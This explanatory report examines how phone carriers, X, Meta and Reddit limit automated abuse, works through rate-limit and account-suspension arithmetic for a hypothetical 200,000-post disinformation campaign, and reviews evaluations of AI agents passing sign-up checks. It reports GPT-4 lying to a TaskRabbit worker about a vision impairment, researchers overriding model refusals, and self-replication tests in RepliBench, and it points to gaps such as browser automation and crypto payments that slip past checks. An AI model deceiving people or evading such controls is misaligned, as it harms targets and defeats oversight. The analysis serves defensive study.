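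The FCC can punish providers that don't answer. Every provider has to file information about its business and its measures against robocalls in a federal database. On November 13, 2026, the FCC removed eight providers that had ignored repeated requests, and gave other providers two days to block all traffic from them. This is a severe penalty because a phone company can sell little service if no other company will connect to it. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, but we can't tell from that figure how many had carried illegal calls, or how often tracing identifies a person.

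Even a perfect trace identifies only an account, so finding the person behind it depends partly on how long Twilio keeps evidence about the account holder. Persona deletes its copies of identity documents within a year, and Twilio keeps no copies. Twilio retains the customer's profile under its privacy policy, so investigators may still get a name and address, but perhaps not the photograph that would help them tell a real customer from an impostor.

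### One threatening call and a mass campaign

The table compares a single threat with a campaign of many thousands of calls or texts, both directed at American numbers through a service like Twilio.

| Check | One threatening call | Mass campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Trial restrictions | Block a call to any number the account has not verified | Block it |
| Profile and identity documents | Apply once, before the first call | Apply to every account; high call rates need a business profile |
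| Limits on calls per second and simultaneous calls | Have no effect | Slow it down |
| Conditions on average call length | Have nothing to measure | May expose it, if the customer has bought a higher rate |
| Text registration | Does not apply to calls | Applies to texts, with review of samples and daily caps |
| Caller-ID attestation | Helps only if the number is false | Helps only if the number is false |
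| Tracing | Begins after the harm | Can begin while the campaign is still running |

An agent placing a single call has to pass the identity checks, but it faces little further screening if it already has an approved account. Sending a threat by text from a new Twilio account is somewhat harder than making one by phone, because a human reviewer would first have to approve the sender's campaign.

A campaign is easier to restrain because it takes time. If a sole proprietor texts 100,000 people over 33 days, recipients have a month to complain, and a three-day trace could still prevent about nine-tenths of the messages.

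The FCC's proposed penalties would also give providers more reason to worry about campaigns than about single calls. The agency wants to fine a provider for each illegal call that results from poor identity checks, and PolicyRisk's *FCC Wants Phone Companies to Verify Every Customer* puts the proposed base amount at $2,500. At that rate, one day of 30-second calls from a single individual account could cost the provider $21.6 million. One bomb threat would cost it $2,500, probably less than a serious attempt to recognise such a call in advance would cost.

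## How do social-media services limit posting by software?

Alongside the campaign of false posts about Trump and Pelosi, Desai and Riedl describe a harmless one. A business owner gives an agent material about a new product and asks for two weeks of posts tailored to X, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Snapchat and Reddit. At three posts a day, her agent would publish 42 on X. The user behind the false posts wants 200,000 in the same two weeks, made to look like the work of many people. A single post from either campaign may look ordinary, so the services rely heavily on volume limits and on rules about who may run how many accounts.

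### Getting access to X

X, formerly Twitter, publishes its prices and many of its limits. According to X, to use its API the business owner signs in to the developer site with her X account, accepts an agreement and describes what she plans to do. A language model could write this description, as it could with Twilio's campaign forms. She then registers an "app", a program that will use the API, and receives its keys. The app can post from her account, and from other people's accounts if they authorise it.

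She also has to buy credits in advance. X charges $0.015 for a post and $0.20 for a post with a link. Her 42 posts would cost $0.63, or $8.40 if each linked to her shop. The hostile campaign would cost $3,000 without links and $40,000 with them. The higher price for links probably discourages advertisers and fraudsters, who need people to click a link, more than it discourages people spreading political lies.

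Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that X previously offered only flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, so small customers faced a much higher entry price. Commercial users still need a separate enterprise plan. Paying per post makes small experiments cheaper for everyone, including people who want to test how X reacts to abuse.

Prepayment also protects customers from a faulty agent, but only if they set it up carefully. They can set a spending limit for each billing period, and X blocks further requests once they reach it. If they turn on automatic top-ups instead, X allows at most one every five minutes. With top-ups of $25, an amount X gives as an example, a faulty agent could still spend $7,200 a day. Much of that money would have to go on reading posts, because X limits how many the agent can write.

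### Fifty posts a day

X says an unverified account may publish 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. The limit counts posts made through the website, the mobile app and the API together, and X divides it into half-hourly allowances. An account is "unverified" if its holder has not paid for a blue checkmark, so verification here is mainly a check of payment rather than of identity documents.

X recently and quietly cut its limit from 2,400 posts a day to 50 posts and 200 replies, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. An archived copy of X's help page still gave the old figure on May 5, 2026, according to heise online's article *X*.

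X's API separately limits each user to 200 posting requests in 15 minutes and 300 in three hours, counted across all the apps the user has authorised. The three-hour limit works out to 2,400 posts a day, the same as the old daily limit. An unverified account now reaches its 50-post limit long before that. A paying account may still be able to publish up to 2,400 a day, although X's help page does not clearly give a daily figure for paying users.

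On X, a self-serve API customer's software can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of that account's posts. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reported the change in February and quoted X's head of product, Nikita Bier, calling the plan "Operation Kill the bots". An unverified account's daily allowance includes 200 replies, four-fifths of the total, and the rule removes nearly all of them for most accounts that use the API.

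X's reply rule is a strong check because software can apply it by looking up whether the post's author invited the account to reply, without judging the reply's content. But PiunikaWeb goes too far in suggesting that reply spam will fail unless people type their replies themselves. The rule covers only the API, so it doesn't apply to an agent that controls a browser and types into the same reply box as a person.

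### Rules that depend on detection

X can enforce its reply rule automatically. It has to discover violations of many other rules before it can act on them. The most relevant ones appear in X's *Automation rules* and X's *Developer Guidelines*:

- A developer may not run several accounts for substantially the same purpose. Separate accounts that announce when the Hubble telescope passes over different cities are fine.
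- An automated account must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and be linked to an account that a person manages.
- Anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot needs X's written approval first.
- Software may use X only through the API. X threatens to suspend accounts permanently if they automate its website.

The business owner can follow these rules without much trouble. The hostile user would have to break almost all of them, because 200,000 posts can't pass as the work of independent people if the accounts name the same operator. X can suspend such accounts for breaking the rules, but the rules don't stop the first post. The label and the named operator mostly make it easier to trace people who weren't trying to hide.

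X records the name of the app in the data attached to each post made through its API, which helps investigators trace posts even when the user is dishonest. If they find that one false post came from an unfamiliar app, they have good reason to suspect other posts from the same app. Posts that an agent types on the website don't carry the app's name, so an agent that is banned from the API and switches to the website may be harder to trace.

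X's terms that took effect on October 9, 2026 also make users responsible for features that X describes as performing "autonomous actions on your behalf". This gives the business owner a reason to supervise her agent, but it has no obvious effect on an agent that has left its operator's control.

### Meta and Reddit ask more questions in advance

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does more of its checking before an app launches publicly. A developer can test an app on accounts that she and her colleagues control. Before the app can post for other customers, it generally has to go through Meta's app review. The developer must explain why the app needs each permission and provide a screen recording of how people will use it. Meta may also ask for documents about her business.

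Since 2018 Meta has not let outside apps publish to personal Facebook profiles through its API. They can publish to Pages, which represent businesses, organisations and public figures. A business owner can therefore use an agent to post through the API, but the restriction is a serious obstacle to a hostile campaign that invents ordinary citizens, because they would need personal profiles. An agent could still try to operate those profiles through the website, where app review doesn't apply.

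App review has a similar weakness to the text-message registration that American carriers require. Reviewers see how the developer intends people to use the app, but not what each customer will later publish. A customer who connects an agent to an approved scheduling tool doesn't go through review, so Meta has to rely on its account limits and screening. Czuryszkiewicz (2026), writing for the posting-software seller bundle.social, advises developers to get an Instagram account's current publishing limit from the API because Meta's documents give different numbers.

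Reddit used to let developers create API keys without approval. In late 2025 it introduced an approval process that asks them to describe their project first. It also caps free use at an average of 100 requests a minute for each app. An app could in theory make 144,000 requests a day at that rate, so the cap does much more to protect Reddit's servers than to prevent a persuasion campaign.

Volunteer moderators control another set of checks on new Reddit accounts. Many Reddit communities automatically remove posts from accounts that are only a few days old or have little "karma", a score that rises when other users vote for an account's contributions. Moderators often keep these thresholds secret. Because the thresholds differ between communities, an agent with a new account may be able to post in one community but not in another. The thresholds also make older accounts more valuable to anyone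 who wants to skip the wait.

### The token bucket

Many services enforce rate limits with a method called a token bucket. The bucket holds up to b tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the service refuses new requests or delays them.

A customer can make at most b + rt requests in t seconds, using the b tokens in a full bucket and the rt tokens that arrive during that time. The capacity b limits the size of a sudden burst, and the refill rate r limits the total over a long period.

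Suppose a service gives each account a bucket of 10 tokens, refills it at 50 tokens a day, and uses one token per post. The business owner's agent could announce her product in ten posts at once, then publish another about every 29 minutes. Over 14 days it could publish at most 10 + 50 × 14 = 710 posts. Doubling the bucket's capacity to 20 would raise that total only to 720, while doubling the refill rate would raise it to 1,410.

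The first request from a full bucket always passes, whether it is a product announcement or a false post that starts a panic, because the bucket's capacity, b, must be at least 1 for anyone to post at all.

X's *Rate Limits* describes a different method, in which most API limits reset every 15 minutes. Such a limit can briefly let through more requests than its nominal amount. A paying account could make 200 posting requests just before a reset and another 100 just after it, reaching the three-hour limit of 300. A token bucket with a capacity of 200 would stop the account soon after the first 200 requests.

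When an app exceeds a limit, X returns an error called "429 Too Many Requests". X's replies also show how many requests remain and when the limit will reset, so well-designed software can slow down when needed. X advises developers to have their programs wait longer after each refusal. The wait is a nuisance for an honest business, but it may barely hinder an agent that has two weeks to finish a campaign.

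### Keys, accounts and addresses

The effect of a limit depends on what the service counts. If it counts requests by key, all accounts that post through the same app share one allowance. According to Czuryszkiewicz, X allows each app 10,000 posts in 24 hours. Czuryszkiewicz also found that X's documents list both 100 and 200 posts per 15 minutes as the limit for each user. The hostile campaign needs about 14,300 posts a day, so it would need two apps to finish on time, although X forbids developers from registering duplicate apps to get around its limits.

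Such a limit also affects honest services. A scheduling tool with 5,000 customers would reach 10,000 posts a day at an average of two per customer. Large services therefore need special terms, and a social-media company that grants them must decide how much to trust the service's own checks on its customers.

When a service limits requests per account, users can get a larger total allowance by opening more accounts, but not by switching apps. If each of n accounts has its own token bucket with capacity b and refill rate r, up to n(b + rt) requests can pass in time t. New accounts may also start with full buckets, so suspending an account is less effective if the user can replace it quickly. This is one reason to give new accounts lower limits than old ones.

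Some limits instead apply to a network address. Czuryszkiewicz gives the example of Bluesky, a competitor of X, where one limit allows each address 3,000 requests in five minutes. This can restrain someone who runs many accounts on the same machine. But everyone in a university or office may share an address, so the limit has to be loose. Bluesky's would allow 864,000 requests a day, more than four times the number of posts in the whole hostile campaign, so other limits would be needed to stop the campaign.

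### How many accounts would 200,000 posts need?

In the simplest case, each account publishes 50 posts a day and none is suspended. Each account then publishes 700 posts in 14 days, so the campaign needs 286 accounts to publish 200,000 posts (200,000 ÷ 700 = 285.7, rounded up).

Now suppose that the service suspends each active account with a probability of 0.2 at the end of every day. All the accounts are active on the first day, 80% on the second, 64% on the third and so on. The expected number of active days in two weeks is:

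1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹³ = (1 − 0.8¹⁴) ÷ 0.2 = 4.8 days

An account now publishes about 239 posts on average before the service suspends it or the campaign ends. The campaign needs 837 accounts, nearly three times as many as before.

Both inputs are illustrative. Fifty posts a day happens to match X's current limit for unverified accounts, so the figure of 286 also applies to X if X suspends no accounts. The daily suspension rate of 20% is not an estimate for X or any other service. The table shows the answer for other suspension rates and two other posting speeds. Five posts a day might suit an account meant to look like an ordinary person's, while 2,400 a day is the most X's three-hour API limit would allow a paying account.

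| Posts per account per day | No suspensions | 5% suspended daily | 20% suspended daily | 50% suspended daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,858 | 3,904 | 8,369 | 20,002 |
| 50 | 286 | 391 | 837 | 2,001 |
| 2,400 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 42 |

X's cut from 2,400 posts a day to 50 for unverified accounts multiplied the number of these accounts a user needs by 48, whereas raising the daily suspension rate from zero to 20% multiplies it by about three. Paying for verification might reverse much of this increase, but the payments could be traced to the user.

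However, six accounts that each have to post every 36 seconds, day and night, could hardly pass for a popular movement. A user who wants the posts to look like they come from ordinary people may post much more slowly than the service allows, in which case the need to be believable restricts the campaign more than the rate limit does.

If all 837 accounts started on the first day, they would publish 41,850 posts that day but only about 2,300 on the last. Desai and Riedl's user wants to simulate growing public support, but this pattern would look more like a movement dying out. To publish a steady 14,286 posts a day, the user would have to start with 286 accounts and replace about 57 of them every night. That takes about 1,030 accounts in all, because many of the replacements would have only a few days left to post.

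The calculation's weakest assumption is that suspensions are independent. If the accounts post through the same two apps or repeat the same claims, X may discover them as a group and suspend hundreds at once. The campaign could then end on the third day even if the average suspension rate had been low until then. If X never connects the accounts, it has to find them one at a time, which favours the user.

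It also counts posts, not readers. X can remove an account's posts from search results without suspending the account, so a campaign might publish all 200,000 posts and reach very few people.

Sending the posts costs $3,000 at X's prices if none has a link, which would not deter a government or a well-funded group. The main obstacle is getting hundreds or thousands of accounts that X doesn't shut down, and how hard that is depends on the price of ready-made accounts.

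### How long do automated accounts survive?

Public evidence on the survival of automated accounts is limited, partly because outsiders face legal obstacles. X requires API users to get its written permission before publishing findings about behaviour that breaks its rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data, and X tells those seeking access under the Act to contact it separately.

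In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Kristina Radivojevic, Paul Brenner and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame read the rules of eight services (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, TikTok and X), then tested enforcement by trying to publish a harmless post with a bot on each. They succeeded on all eight. Meta's services were the hardest to post on, and suspended the researchers' accounts three times before an attempt succeeded. TikTok's CAPTCHAs caused some difficulty, while Reddit, Mastodon and X caused very little.

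The Notre Dame test accounts were still online when the researchers published their results. An account with a 20% risk of suspension each day would have only a 4% chance of staying online for two weeks, so the test accounts probably faced a much lower risk. But they had published a harmless message and then done very little. An account that publishes 50 political posts a day gives a service far more to detect, and the test can't show how much sooner it would be suspended.

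For about four months in late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted comments written by language models to r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

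The moderators then published the names of 13 accounts and said Reddit had already removed others. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts and had now banned all of them. So Reddit's checks found some of the accounts without help, but enough stayed active for the researchers to complete the experiment.

This is better evidence about small-scale persuasion than about mass posting. The researchers published about 14 comments a day across all their accounts, and at that rate 200,000 would take 39 years. Hardly any rate limit would have affected them. In a draft they later decided not to publish, they reported that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. That result never went through peer review, but if it is even roughly right, an agent may not need 200,000 posts to influence a community.

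Both studies also predate the restrictions that X introduced in 2026. The reply rule and the 50-post limit have probably made large campaigns through the API harder. But neither restriction would have prevented the single test post at Notre Dame, and an account limited to 50 posts a day could have published all of the Zurich comments in 35 days.

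## Can abuse screening recognise a harmful plan?

Reddit detected many of the Zurich researchers' accounts even though they posted too little to reach a rate limit, so it must have noticed something other than volume. Abuse screening looks for these other signs, usually in one message, request or account at a time. A harmful plan is harder to recognise because it consists of several steps, most of which may be harmless on their own.

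### What a service can examine

The most obvious signal of a harmful plan is the content of a message. Software can compare links and images with those from known scams, and a language model can check the text for threats. This should work well on a plainly worded bomb threat, but much less well on a first contact that looks like an ordinary post.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that attracted people with AI-generated religious, political and celebrity posts. The operators told anyone who responded that they had won a prize but had to pay to collect it. People who saw the posts often took them for ordinary junk and may never have reported them, so complaints were a weak signal. Links between the accounts gave Meta much better evidence. A few devices connected to a very large number of accounts, and the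 posts contained coded strings that the operators probably used to track the campaign.

Timing and volume can show that software is making the requests, as with Instinct's constant requests to Resy. A service can also check the reputation of the network address and count how many accounts use it. But signs of automation are less useful now that honest customers have agents too. Akamai, which sells bot detection, argues that sorting bots into good and bad is no longer enough and that services have to work out what a bot is meant to do.

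Account age is another common signal, and it gives people a reason to stockpile accounts. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that it believes somebody was storing for later scams. The accounts had posted little or nothing and had few connections, so Meta had little of the behaviour that screening usually relies on. It found them partly through their Hindi names, which software had apparently combined in ways a native speaker would rarely use.

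Some systems try to identify a bad account before it does anything. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes one at Facebook that uses an account's position in the network of connections between users. It learns first from many roughly labelled accounts, then from accounts that people labelled carefully. For each account, it gives a yes-or-no answer for each of several kinds of abuse, such as spam and scams.

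### From a score to a decision

Most screening software combines its signals into a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a Meta system chooses the way Instagram and Facebook respond to accounts suspected of scraping, the automated copying of users' data.

Before the new system, Instagram used several programs to score accounts for signs of automation and disabled any account whose highest score reached a threshold. Facebook disabled a suspected account if it was new, had a high general abuse score or had recently gone through recovery as a hijacked account. It sent other suspected accounts through recovery.

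The new system predicts the result of each possible response. On Instagram, it could do nothing, show a warning, require a CAPTCHA, text a code to the user's phone, log the account out or disable it temporarily. It considers signals such as the account's age, its request rate, earlier penalties and the number of accounts at the same network address. From these it estimates how much abuse would continue after each response and how much honest use Instagram would lose. It then generally picks the response with the lowest total of

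abuse + w × cost

where w is the weight the company gives to honest use. Wilson and colleagues explain this with spam, where w is the number of spam posts the company would tolerate to avoid blocking one honest post. The table applies the formula to an account that might belong to a spammer or to an enthusiastic shopkeeper. The estimates are invented.

| Response | Spam posts that still appear | Honest posts lost | Total if w = 5 | Total if w = 1 |
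|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Require a CAPTCHA | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

For the same evidence, the system would require a CAPTCHA at a weight of 5 and disable the account at a weight of 1. A suspension therefore reflects the company's priorities as well as the evidence about the account.

In a two-week trial in 2023, Wilson and colleagues compared about 546,000 Instagram accounts suspected of scraping under the new system with about as many under the old rule. Scraping was 59% lower under the new system, with no significant loss of honest use. On Facebook, where the old rules were better than Instagram's, scraping was only 4.5% lower.

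Scrapers adapted to some of the system's responses. A new warning on Instagram reduced scraping by 15% in its first trial, and the system chose it 13% of the time. A month later that share had fallen to 4%, because some of the abusive accounts had resumed scraping almost immediately after seeing the warning. The system could adjust because scraping continues for days and the engineers retrained the system daily.

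### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its screen catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it catches 99 harmful requests and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

This screen is very good, since a harmful request is 990 times as likely to trigger it as a harmless one (0.99 ÷ 0.001). But before screening, the odds that a request is harmful are only about 1 to 100,000. Multiplying them by 990 gives the odds that a flagged request is harmful, which are about 1 to 101. The table shows how the same screen would perform if harmful requests were more common.

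| Harmful share of 10 million requests | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten of the company's removals was a mistake, which is close to the top row. Meta removes a lot of fairly common material, so its figure is weak evidence of how well anyone could screen for rare crimes.

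If the service in the example blocked every flagged request, it would refuse about 101 honest requests for each harmful one. That might be tolerable if an honest customer could try again or solve a CAPTCHA. Automatically suspending flagged accounts would be much worse, because a business that sends 1,000 ordinary requests a day could expect one false flag a day and would soon lose its account.

Human review would avoid many of these mistakes, but at five minutes per flag it would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. The service would also have to decide whether to hold each request until someone reviews it, since a newsletter can usually wait an hour but a phone call often can't.

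The service could also raise its threshold for flagging requests. For half of its flags to be correct while it still caught 99 harmful requests, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.001%. In practice, raising the threshold would also let more harmful requests through.

A better option is to combine a weak signal with a different kind of evidence. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) gives an example from a platform whose users deal with drivers. Only 16% of the users flagged by one warning sign were abusive. Looking for drivers with unusual concentrations of flagged users raised that share to more than 91%, while still catching over 99% of the abusive users. A stricter threshold raised the share to about 94% but caught only about 90% of the abusive users.

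Looking for clusters of accounts works because organised abusers use many accounts that have something in common. An agent that makes one call from its owner's account creates no such cluster. Its other steps might reveal a harmful plan, but it may have taken them on other companies' services.

### A plan divided among several services

Suppose an agent tries to trick a firm into paying a false invoice. It e-mails the firm, puts up a web page for an invented supplier on a code host, and phones to ask when the payment will arrive. The e-mail provider handles a polite business message, the code host stores one small web page among millions, and the telephone service connects a two-minute call for a customer in good standing.

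Suppose that one customer in 100,000 is running such a fraud and that each of the three steps is ten times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. Each company, seeing only one step, would put the odds of fraud at about 1 to 10,000, far too low to justify any action. Someone who could see all three steps would put the odds at about 1 to 100, if the signs were independent. Together, the three weak signals would be about as informative as the very good screen above, but they would still not justify an automatic suspension.

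Real scams are often divided in this way. Meta writes that "no single defender sees the whole of a scam" and splits a financial scam into five stages: building infrastructure, preparing accounts and websites, making contact, taking the money and cleaning up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used several companies' services. The scammers bought social-media advertisements for a dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. The advertisements led to a chatbot, the chatbot sent the men to Telegram, and the men paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. Such a payment may look to a bank like any other transfer to a stranger.

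### How companies share what they find

Companies can combine some of these partial views by exchanging signals. Meta shares information about fraud with more than 95 partners, through its own ThreatExchange platform and a separate body called the Global Signal Exchange. Meta says these exchanges led to the removal of hundreds of thousands of scam links and other items. In May 2026 it also ran a joint operation against scam centres with other companies and police forces. The operation removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other items, and contributed to 63 arrests.

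Lantern is a similar programme against child sexual exploitation. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies belonged to it at the end of 2025, and 15 of them had shared signals that year. About 96% of the 983,602 signals were web addresses or hashes, which are short codes that let a company recognise another copy of a known file. Fewer than 1% were account details. Hashes work well against images that offenders copy repeatedly, but they would do little against an agent that writes a new message to each recipient and never handles a forbidden file.

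Account details are rarer but can reveal more about a plan. In one Lantern case, Meta investigated a network that was producing and distributing abuse material, then shared its findings. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to identify 18 accounts that appeared to be buying or selling the material. The Tech Coalition reports that the payments would have been hard to recognise without Meta's help.

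Leads shared between companies have also exposed groups that used language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts and passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

Published reports can help in the same way. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI credits a public report by Anthropic with helping it link an influence operation to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

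OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) shows how the same scam can look different to two companies. The scammers wrote a whole group conversation about investments and translated it from Chinese in one block. A target who joined one of their WhatsApp groups saw half a dozen people chatting. Text that looks suspicious as a single translation request can pass for an ordinary group chat when it is spread over six accounts. OpenAI could follow the scheme into WhatsApp partly because the scammers had happened to text one of its investigators.

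These cases are good evidence that sharing can expose an operation, but companies choose which ones to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does. The groups involved also operated long enough for investigators to share findings. The network that WhatsApp reported may have been in contact with hundreds of targets by the time OpenAI banned it. An agent that finished its plan in an afternoon would give investigators much less time to work together.

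Companies could respond faster if they acted on each other's signals automatically, but then one company's mistakes would spread to the others. BSR, a consultancy that has assessed Lantern, warns that people could wrongly lose access to several services if companies act on unsubstantiated signals. Lantern therefore requires companies to review each signal and make their own decisions.

### What the model's developer can see

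A developer that runs the model for its users can see much more of what an agent does than any of these services can. Chan and colleagues point out that whoever operates an agent can generally see all of its outputs, while an outside service sees only the ones that concern it. In the invoice example, the developer could see the letter, the web page and the phone call, along with the instruction that led to them. In Zittrain's example of the boring class, it could compare the agent's threatening call with the student's harmless request, which the telephone service would never see.

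The developer may still not look, or may keep no record, to protect users' privacy. It has a base-rate problem too, because harmless users make many of the same requests. Meta, for example, allows educational and defensive uses of its AI models, and has to distinguish them from requests by people who want to attack somebody.

The developer also knows little about what happens after the agent acts. OpenAI often has to use what scammers type into ChatGPT to estimate the damage, and it can't verify their claims. The outside services know who answered, complained and paid, and their device and payment records might identify the person responsible.

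A user can also divide a plan among several models, including some that run on the user's own machine. OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which is apparently how OpenAI learned about the rest of the operation. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help, and they described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and AI models running on the operators' own systems.

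## Can AI agents pass sign-up and identity checks unaided?

An agent that has left its operator's control and has no logins must open its own accounts before it can carry out any of these plans. Since 2023, researchers have tested how far agents can get in opening accounts, mostly to find out whether an AI system could buy computing power and copy itself without human help.

The results of sign-up tests are easy to misread. An agent may fail because it can't sign up or because the model behind it refuses to. It may succeed only because a researcher did the difficult part or the test used an easy imitation of a real check.

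### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4

The best-known test became public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team (now METR), had tested early versions of the model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included an excerpt in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied with a made-up excuse.

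ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* includes the full transcript, which shows that the agent had substantial help. The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit account, an e-mail address, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. In the prompt, they told it that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images, and that its task was to hire someone to open an account for it with a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. The agent had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, described each page to it in text, and was fairly forgiving when its commands were unclear.

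The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's questions. Sixteen minutes after the first greeting, the worker reported that the account was open. But when the agent tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. The model proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have seen it either. The researcher replaced this idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

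The agent then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but the site showed it a second puzzle. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but it had expired by the time the agent submitted the solution. The researcher ended the test before the agent had logged in to the account.

GPT-4 did not get past these checks unaided. The researchers had already supplied the account and card that TaskRabbit requires, the worker handled the sign-up, and nobody passed the final login. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, since the hint only covered whom to ask.

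The episode is better evidence about CAPTCHAs than about GPT-4, because the worker solved the puzzles without knowing who would use the account. Hiring the worker was also slow and cost $28.64 before the tip. That price might be acceptable for one account, but not for the hundreds that a campaign of false posts would need.

### When the model refuses

ARC Evals stopped giving hints in its next round of tests. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and ran each on 12 tasks, for 48 runs in total. The agents worked mostly on the live internet, while a person checked actions that could affect others and simulated some of the results.

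The agents often failed to open accounts with services such as e-mail providers, so the researchers supplied the accounts for most tasks in order to test the agents' other abilities. In one task, the agent received a Twilio account and had to use it to phone a given number and say a given phrase. This measured whether the agent could work out how to use Twilio's API, but did not test whether it could have signed up for Twilio itself.

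In another run, an agent had to trick a student into revealing their university password. The student had agreed to be part of the test, and the researchers intercepted the agent's e-mails. The agent needed somewhere to put a fake login page, so it tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies. A security check stopped it at the first. At the second, it kept clicking on the wrong part of the page until it was stuck in a loop. Only the first failure is evidence that a check works, because the agent's clicking errors would have stopped it even at a company with no checks.

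Kinniment and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal. In an "ethical refusal", the model declines because a request is wrong or illegal. In an "ability refusal", it falsely states that it cannot do something. One agent that had to make a phone call found Twilio by itself, then wrote that it could not sign up because an AI language model cannot create accounts. Someone who looked only at the outcome might have wrongly concluded that Twilio's sign-up process had stopped the agent.

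The researchers wanted to measure ability, so they overrode both kinds of refusal. They intervened ten times in the password task, on about 6% of the agent's actions. The Claude agent sometimes objected even to using login details the researchers had given it.

This makes the 2023 results a poor guide to what an ordinary user's agent would have done, because that agent would have stopped at the first refusal. The results better indicate what a model could do after somebody had downloaded it and retrained it to refuse less often. A service can't tell from a sign-up form which kind of agent filled it in, so it can't rely on the model to refuse. Refusals in which a model says it is unable to do the task have probably become rarer, since developers now sell agents on the promise that they will fill in forms and use accounts.

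### The identity check that every model failed

Two years later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a much larger set of tests called *RepliBench* (2025), with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover what an AI system would need to spread on its own, which AISI divides into getting a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money and computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying there. AISI ran seven leading models in a closed environment, imitating outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

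In one family of tasks, the agent had to open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AISI simulated the sign-up, including the codes that AWS sends by e-mail and text message. It reports that models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency.

AISI's simulated sign-ups are better evidence of how well agents handle forms than of how they would fare against the checks behind the forms. An agent that completes one can follow the steps, read a code and type it into the right box. That was an advance on 2023, when an agent could get stuck clicking the wrong part of a page. But AISI also simulated the text messages, so the agent presumably did not need a real phone number, and the simulated company had no fraud department to check the customer's card or network address.

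In another family of tasks, the agent had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an identity card for an invented person, both good enough to fool a simple "know your customer" check. Every model failed, and many drew cards that looked more like diagrams than documents. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services without human help.

Image generators improved markedly after AISI ran the tests, and it predicted that later models would do substantially better on the identity check. By late 2026, that prediction is a more useful guide to what agents can do than the original score.

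Even so, an agent with a perfect score on AISI's task could still fail Twilio's check, which also involves official databases and a test for a live person. An invented person would not be in a government database, however good the picture. A better picture would help an agent more at a company that checks only the picture, or when the details belong to a real person who doesn't know they are being used.

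Identity checks protect only the services that use them. AISI's models could already send cryptocurrency, so an agent with some money could avoid the one check that all of them failed by choosing a provider that accepts cryptocurrency without asking who the customer is.

#### Ten attempts or three

AISI measured success with pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks.

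This sounds more reliable than it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent needs a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt, or one in 15, to have a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Whether that rate is good enough depends on how many attempts a service allows. Twilio allows three for its document check, which would give the same agent about a 19% chance of passing. On a website that lets anyone start again with a new e-mail address, the agent could keep trying.

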